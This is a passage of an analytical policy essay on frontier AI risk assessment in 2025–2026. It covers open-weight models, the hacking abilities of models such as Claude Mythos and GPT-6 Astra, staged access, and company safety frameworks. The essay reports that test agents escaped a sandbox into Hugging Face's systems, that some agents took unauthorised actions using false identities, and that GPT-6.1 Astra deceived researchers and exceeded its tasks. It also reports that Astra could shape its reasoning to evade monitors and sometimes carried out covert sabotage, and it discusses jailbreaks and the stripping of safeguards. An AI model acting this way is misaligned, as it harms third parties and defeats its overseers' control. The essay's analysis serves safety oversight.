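Within those limits, the review improved the evidence. METR noticed that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so whether a model counted as High seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures. METR asked for further checks, and OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance, then ran all the models again. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss extra training in finding errors in laboratory procedures. The model card records a recommendation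 to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured the same skill.

METR's remaining concern was about the definition of High. OpenAI had published a description of the level and reference scores for some tests, such as 36.4% on the test of unpublished procedures, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It had not published how many of these scores a model must pass to count as High, or why. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not that either model was below High.

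METR also identified a threat that OpenAI's assumptions exclude. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. An attacker could then start from a far more capable model without paying for the training.

### The rivals that OpenAI did not retrain

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by asking whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the model would not, because on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

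Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own models. They used jailbreaks to get past the refusals of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and they acknowledge that this approach underestimates what those models could do in the worst case.

Comparing a retrained gpt-oss with a rival that hasn't been retrained errs on the side of caution in the release decision, because it probably makes gpt-oss look riskier than a fairer comparison would. Suppose retraining raises gpt-oss from 50 to 55 on some test, and the rival scores 50 without retraining. The release seems to add five points, but if the same retraining would also bring the rival to 55, the release adds nothing.

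The gap in the evidence matters more for judging the rival models, which were already public. An attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed could also retrain Kimi K2, and the study does not show how dangerous it would become. If a retrained Kimi K2 were close to High, it would be little reassurance that gpt-oss is no more dangerous than Kimi K2. Test scores also leave out cost. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and it adds risk if it is cheaper to run or retrain than an equally capable rival. Wallace and colleagues mention this possibility.

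### How small steps add up

The marginal standard has a more serious problem when every developer uses it. In an invented example, the best open model scores 40 on a test of biological skill, and a score of 50 would count as High. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last.

| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added to the starting point |
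|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 3 points. Since some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide, a developer might report no clear difference from the previous best. Yet the fourth release takes open models past the High threshold, and nobody can withdraw it. A rule based on absolute risk would have stopped that release.

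Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by comparing it with o3. But the baseline can also change quickly, as it did during OpenAI's study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI used their scores to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. SecureBio had finished its tests before those models appeared, and it found that the retrained gpt-oss scored a few points higher than the best open model then available.

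A fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools OpenAI measures uplift against, would prevent the problem. Tse and colleagues instead suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. They also recommend lighter checks for open models well below the best closed ones. This is harder to defend because the best closed models keep improving, so an open model could be far behind them and still be more dangerous than anything available two years earlier.

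### The case for the marginal standard

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a marginal-risk method that keeps assessors from attributing risk to an open model for providing information people can already find through a web search. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also considered marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks rather than restrict open-weight models at that time.

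Withholding a model also means losing its benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building. Researchers can examine how the model works internally, and security teams can adapt it to find flaws in their own software. If ten equivalent models are already available, withholding an eleventh gives up some of these benefits and protects almost nobody.

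*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closed models share part of the problem. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI never released but which customers could fine-tune, so withholding weights does not prevent this. However, a company that offers fine-tuning can check the training data, close an account or withdraw the service, and it loses these controls once people have the weights.

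The marginal standard is therefore most persuasive for a model that resembles several others and is far below a dangerous level of capability. Close to that level, the permanence of a release should count for more. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had before because they lacked ways to intervene after release. That seems a better reason for a wider safety margin. Tse and colleagues reach that conclusion, and argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

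Developers can also release a model in stages instead of immediately choosing between publishing and withholding the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They also say developers should retest the affected parts whenever the form of release changes. A company that moves from hosting a model to offering it for download therefore can't rely only on the refusal rate it measured for the hosted version.

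### Filtering the training data

If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which should be harder than removing its refusals. Methods that try to erase knowledge after training have done poorly. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best of these methods.

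O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that filtering training data was effective against knowledge useful for biological weapons. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues describe several studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

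OpenAI's result was less encouraging. For gpt-oss, it reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons material and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way. After removing the refusals from both models, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

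These findings are compatible. Halving the amount of biology text still leaves a model with plenty to learn from, especially if the same facts appear in many documents. OpenAI also compared two models that may have differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of filtering, it would have needed to train gpt-oss both with and without the biology data, which would have been very expensive. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how a developer filters, and that removing text about a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing text about a narrow topic.

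Filtering also protects less when a model can search the web, as OpenAI's retrained biology model could, because an attacker can supply the missing information while the model is working. A filtered model might still lack the understanding to use what it finds, so a developer should test it both with and without a browser.

### Open models released in 2026

OpenAI's study gave other developers a method to copy. The main outside assessments of the strongest open models of 2026 mostly answered narrower questions.

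Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the best closed models but better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking.

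| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks on known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run code of the attacker's choice | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full completions of that attack | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

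Completing the attack suggests that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended business if somebody gave it initial access. It does not show that the model could break into a well-protected one, because the simulated company had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this, which matters more for the hosted version than for the downloadable one, whose safeguards an attacker could remove anyway.

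Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the general picture. Irregular found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but recorded no verified successes on its hardest set of challenges. Neither assessment tested biology.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects, including persuasion, refusals and knowledge with dangerous uses. It compares Moonshot's hosted model with the published weights on another company's servers. The hosted version had a filter and used extended reasoning, while the other had neither, so it would be difficult to tell which change caused any difference in behavior. Testing the published weights with reasoning switched on would separate the effects.

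CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics in the spring, but did not report on its safeguards. DeepSeek had reported that the model was level with closed models about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included some that are not public, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. A developer that argues from marginal risk also chooses the comparisons, so this disagreement is a good reason to have someone else make them.

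FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek V3.2 still worked on V4 Pro without any changes. A developer could have checked this before release with very little effort.

On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can process text and images. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a distillation of Muse, meaning Meta trained it to imitate a larger model. The model card reproduced in *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk no higher than moderate. That rating appears to draw on Meta's tests of the larger model, described in the company's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*.

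A distilled model can reasonably inherit its larger parent's capability rating, since it will usually be less capable than the parent. But Muse Spark, the parent, runs Meta's own assistant, while outsiders can download Glimmer and retrain it for malicious use. Muse Spark's rating covers a retrained Glimmer only if such training could not raise Glimmer above Muse Spark's level in a dangerous field.

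No comparable assessment of Mistral Large 4 appears to be public. *Hannibal Mistral* reports that several earlier Mistral models stopped refusing harmful requests when a user asked them to play even a simple character. These results don't establish whether the newer model does the same.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones affects how much warning society gets. If open models are eight months behind, a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model will probably appear in a downloadable one about eight months later.

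Estimates of open models' lag vary with the method. Casper and colleagues cite 6 to 12 months. The UK AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's estimate of about 8 months is for the best Chinese models against the best American ones, a slightly different comparison, although the leading Chinese models it tested were open.

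CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them, with an even chance when they are equal. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, that difference multiplies the odds of success by about 13, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek had an even chance. An eight-month gap can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

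That still leaves little time to prepare. In August 2025, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete one of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated attack, even though it was well behind the best closed models at the time. Although Anthropic sells closed models, its co-founder Jack Clark is right to observe in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies control access to powerful models.

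The lag also suggests that biology tests are the most urgent ones for open models. OpenAI began treating a closed model as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trail by 4 to 12 months, a comparable one might have appeared between November 2025 and July 2026. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI applied the High level as a precaution and the lag in biology may differ from the general one. But Kimi K3 came out at the end of that period, and the British and American institutes tested it only for hacking.

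## Stronger hacking skill without a new modality: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a language model in stages as early as 2019. In February of that year it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the following months and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, but it did not stop two researchers outside the company from training and publishing a model of the same size before the full release.

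In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models because the models had become very good at breaking into computers. Neither company had added a new kind of input or output. A gain in hacking skill is easier to miss than the addition of a camera or a terminal, which a developer makes deliberately and can plan tests around. The developer finds out about the gain only if its tests are hard enough to show the difference.

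### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and do so better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic still published a 244-page model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the company's first model card for a model it was not making available commercially.

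Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software, access to Claude Mythos. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and later added many companies and nonprofits that maintain code that other organisations depend on. For most of these partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

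This is a sensible way to choose partners, since one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for building extraordinary models, and few outsiders could check its claims. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments saw a need for independent verification.

### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview and first tested it on exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

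These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to get from one machine to the next. AISI tested this with The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company that it later set for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

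In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

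The newer version had the same name as the old one, so a company that applied the April finding to "Claude Mythos Preview" in May would have unknowingly relied on an assessment of a different version. Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version from a much stronger one from April, and reports that Project Glasswing received the stronger one. If AISI's first test used the early version, its April result understated the capability of the model Anthropic's partners already had. A safety finding should therefore identify the exact version tested.

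As with Kimi K3, these networks had no defenders, so the results are limited evidence about well-protected companies. But they probably understate the model's ability, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and the model was still making progress at that limit.

AISI's simpler tests had become too easy to measure the best models. The institute estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a much smaller token limit, so AISI could no longer estimate the longest task it could complete. Epoch AI combined several hacking tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early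 2025. At that pace, it isn't safe to rely on a test of the previous model to conclude that a new one has no dangerous hacking skill.

### Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic began offering one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 has stricter safeguards and is for general customers, while Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted users who need fewer restrictions. Anthropic has since replaced the original Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. According to Anthropic, all three include Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5.

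Anthropic wrote one system card for Mythos 5 and Fable. The company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This capability assessment also applies to Fable, because the underlying model is the same. A refusal rate applies only to the product it was measured on. If Fable declines 99 of 100 requests to write an attack, Mythos may still fulfil most of them for a security team that has permission.

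The arrangement lets Anthropic sell a model that it would otherwise have to keep from most customers. But anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards gains the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable therefore depends much more on the safeguards than it would if the model were bad at hacking.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Testers have to let a model attempt attacks to find out how well it can hack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a restricted target. The agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

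OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. That is good news for the public, but it also shows why testing is dangerous. The version under test runs without refusals and filters, so it may be far more dangerous than the one any customer will use. If the test environment fails to contain it, little else prevents it from reaching other people's computers.

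OpenAI had not watched all of its tests closely either. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. After the breach, OpenAI extended monitoring to every evaluation that gives tools to a model as capable as Sol. It also isolated higher-risk work from the internet more thoroughly, so that a single compromised program would not provide internet access. For later tests, it used a version of ExploitGym that runs entirely offline.

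AISI had similar trouble in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking tests, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions that the researchers had not authorised, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which relays a Live Science report. In one of the worst cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that it had set some tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete as intended, and that some agents then looked for workarounds.

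A risk assessment that starts when a company is ready to release a model comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. The company has to assess the risks of a test before running it, including who could be hurt if the model gets out of the test environment.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In early August, less than a month after the breach, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. Astra had played no part in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

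| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement of Astra | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Described the new controls, reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No new judgement | Restarted that run |
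| 1 September | Critical | Announced a release with limited access to the hacking skills |
| 3 September | Critical | Released GPT-6 Astra and its system card |

OpenAI had to replace some of its tests to measure Astra's progress. It retired two that it had used to identify High models because the newest models scored too well on them. Astra scored 100% on one of the replacements, ExploitBench, which asks a model to write attacks for 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one instead. OpenAI then built a version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

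| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, run by Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once, run by Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking out of software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out what a program does without its source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

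The definition of Critical concerns attacks on well-protected real systems, so high scores alone do not make a model Critical. OpenAI therefore gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. OpenAI's experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

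Two targets are a small sample, and Irregular, a security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra was still only High, but it chose the stricter rating, and overestimating the risk was safer than underestimating it.

### The promise to halt development

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework sets out such standards for High models but leaves those for Critical models to be written later.

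OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown, and on 18 August OpenAI said that some training and evaluation met the new requirements while a significant amount of other work remained paused. OpenAI specified its safeguards in several steps. Its 7 August list was general and covered isolated test environments, restricted network access, encrypted model weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

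The post of 18 August gave checkable details. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These targets add up to an hour, much shorter than the week it took to discover the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

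On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the safeguards had to prevent malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with Astra's help, and to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra took without any malicious user. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

Read literally, the instruction to halt may never have applied, because OpenAI designated Astra as Critical only on 1 September, after it had specified the safeguards. But on that reading, a developer could always avoid a halt by waiting to designate a model until its safeguards were ready. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it delayed for this reason, and it tightened its controls as soon as it had doubts. A year earlier, however, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without waiting for definitive evidence. If it had likewise treated Astra as Critical on 7 August, the framework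 would have required a halt until OpenAI had written its standard.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI has written a standard. It published a list of the controls it chose and a summary of an internal report that found them sufficient. A standard would specify what any set of controls must achieve and how to measure it, so that an outsider could determine whether Astra's controls fell short. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together.

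### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released Astra to ordinary users with its hacking skills largely blocked, and made more of them available to vetted members of a programme called Daybreak. The standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an attack, while the version available through Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, completed 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to judge which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first, but an attacker could use the same code.

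Astra resisted 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Four outside firms found no serious jailbreak of the full system. OpenAI's own searches found some that produced help with writing attacks, and the company says it has introduced protections against them.

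OpenAI created a test based on the breach to assess the danger that Astra might act on its own. The test gave models extremely hard ExploitGym tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, Astra may have recognised some of the tests. In simulated coding work for OpenAI, its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

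OpenAI also monitors Astra while customers use it. Automated systems check the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause a task when they detect signs that it is exceeding its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these pauses may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The checks run alongside the task, so Astra may do some harm before they stop it.

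OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a problem for these monitors, which is that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. In one test, OpenAI told the models to reason in unusual ways, such as in alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of medium length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage without being noticed, Astra sometimes succeeded. Monitors that can also see the model's actions do better, since an action such as deleting a file is hard to disguise. But a developer would have been wrong to carry over its confidence in the monitoring from Sol to Astra, even though the monitoring itself had improved.

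### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successors

OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model, the one that most reliably did what people intended. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was supposed to need even less human help. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release after the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model did not meet its requirements for staying within a task, getting authorisation and telling users what it had done.

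Astra's good results therefore did not carry over to an update released under nearly the same name. OpenAI found this out before the public could use the update. It had been slower to deal with an incident in June, when an agent assigned to research health spending got into an Australian government website and three other government systems. The website held only aggregated statistics. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them, according to UA.News.

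On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws. It rated the model as Critical and gave it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised attacks on systems whose owners want them tested. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, without the instructions OpenAI uses in the product, the model avoided attacking services outside its permitted scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope in every test. Without them, the older model would go out of scope about 551 times in 10,000 tests and the newer one about seven times, which would still be too many if one of those attacks involved a power station.

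OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, and had cut off their internet access. This closes off one way a model in training could reach outsiders' computers, but customers will still want the finished model to use the web.

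### What staged access achieves

Staged access gives defenders a chance to find flaws before attackers have equally good tools, and the number of flaws suggests that they need that chance. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of the 948, 588 were previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per working attack, so a criminal group with the model could afford part of such a search.

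Finding flaws only helps if someone fixes them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a claim that all of these flaws had been patched, but ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings and that other fixes were still in progress. The second account is more plausible given how many flaws there are. Maintainers have to check each patch, and then millions of organisations have to install it. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives models this information, and Astra's perfect score, even if partly due to memory, suggests that organisations will have to install updates much faster than they used to.

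Defenders with access to the best closed models still have an advantage, but attackers are improving too, and the head start may last only months. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, finished The Last Ones in July, three months after Mythos Preview first did, although much less reliably.

Restricted models can also leak. A criminal could steal an approved user's account, so OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security. Each new partner helps repair more software but adds another account that someone could steal. Others may use a restricted model's answers to distil a copy of it. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post of 30 September about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

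Unequal access is the most serious objection. The first members of Project Glasswing included some of the richest companies in the world, which already employed large security teams. A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, may need the help more. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that even the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. The complaint has some force, because on one test of remote attacks, Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task, whereas GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

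Giving small organisations access sooner would help more than giving everyone the unrestricted model at once, provided the developer also pays for people to review and install the repairs. Without that help, a hospital with one overworked technician gains little from a list of 300 flaws. Releasing the unrestricted model to everyone would not solve this problem, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to repair them all.

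## What company frameworks and laws require when a capability is added

Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their strongest hacking models mostly under rules they wrote themselves. The European Union and California now have legal rules for such models, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. All of these rules are clearest about the release of a new model. When a developer adds a capability to a model already on sale, it usually has to judge whether the change is large enough to require testing.

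### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a High or Critical level, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. It gives four examples:

- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
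- a change in how people can use an existing model, such as fine-tuning, published weights or "significant new features", if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- a minor update or distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly more capable

Image input could count as a significant new feature. OpenAI would then have to decide whether its old reports still apply, but the best evidence for that decision would come from new tests, which it may decide not to run. Its Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The example about minor updates has a similar weakness, because a developer finds an unexpected gain only by looking for one.

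The framework also lets OpenAI reuse earlier work. A model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. That is often true, but GPT-4V needed a new filter because the old one couldn't read screenshots. Some arguments that the framework accepts depend on what a product lacks. For instance, OpenAI may argue that a model cannot cause harm by itself because it cannot act outside the conversation, but this argument no longer holds once OpenAI connects the model to a browser.

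OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Fortune (2025) summarised this as a willingness to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, which makes the policy sound less strict than it is.

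OpenAI promises to publish each area's test results only for "major deployments", which it does not define. A feature added to an old model may therefore come without any document.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When it designated Astra Critical in September 2026, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version, and no later version appears to be public. The company has described parts of what may come next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) before continuing it, and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify its practices. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, a model needs a safety review before it moves from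 research to use inside the company, and another before it is used outside. These reviews could catch an unplanned gain in hacking skill.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy used to require the company to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods (version 2, October 2024). Adding an image encoder trained in a few weeks might not have met either condition.

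Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February. The company now relies mainly on Risk Reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains at release how the model changes the analysis. Version 3.1 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), in force since April, clarified some wording, including the threshold for AI research.

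In the reports, Anthropic explains why it continues to develop and release its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes two further checks. If Anthropic bases its decision partly on marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine the report if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI considers a very high bar.

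One advantage of a fixed schedule over a trigger is that the next report can cover a new feature even if the developer didn't recognise it as important. But if the developer adds image input the day after a report, people may send the model photographs for months before the next one.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to directly addressing added capabilities. Version 3.0, from September 2025, called for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another for any later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Image input fits fairly naturally under "meaningful new capabilities", although Google DeepMind decides what is meaningful. In its account of that version, Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broad assessment that includes identifying risks, analysing capabilities and deciding explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

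In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside the existing critical levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. This matters when a feature is added, because outsiders cannot dispute a judgement that the feature is minor if they never hear about that judgement.

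METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and finds that all of them provide for updating the policy. Such a provision doesn't necessarily specify when the company will reassess a model.

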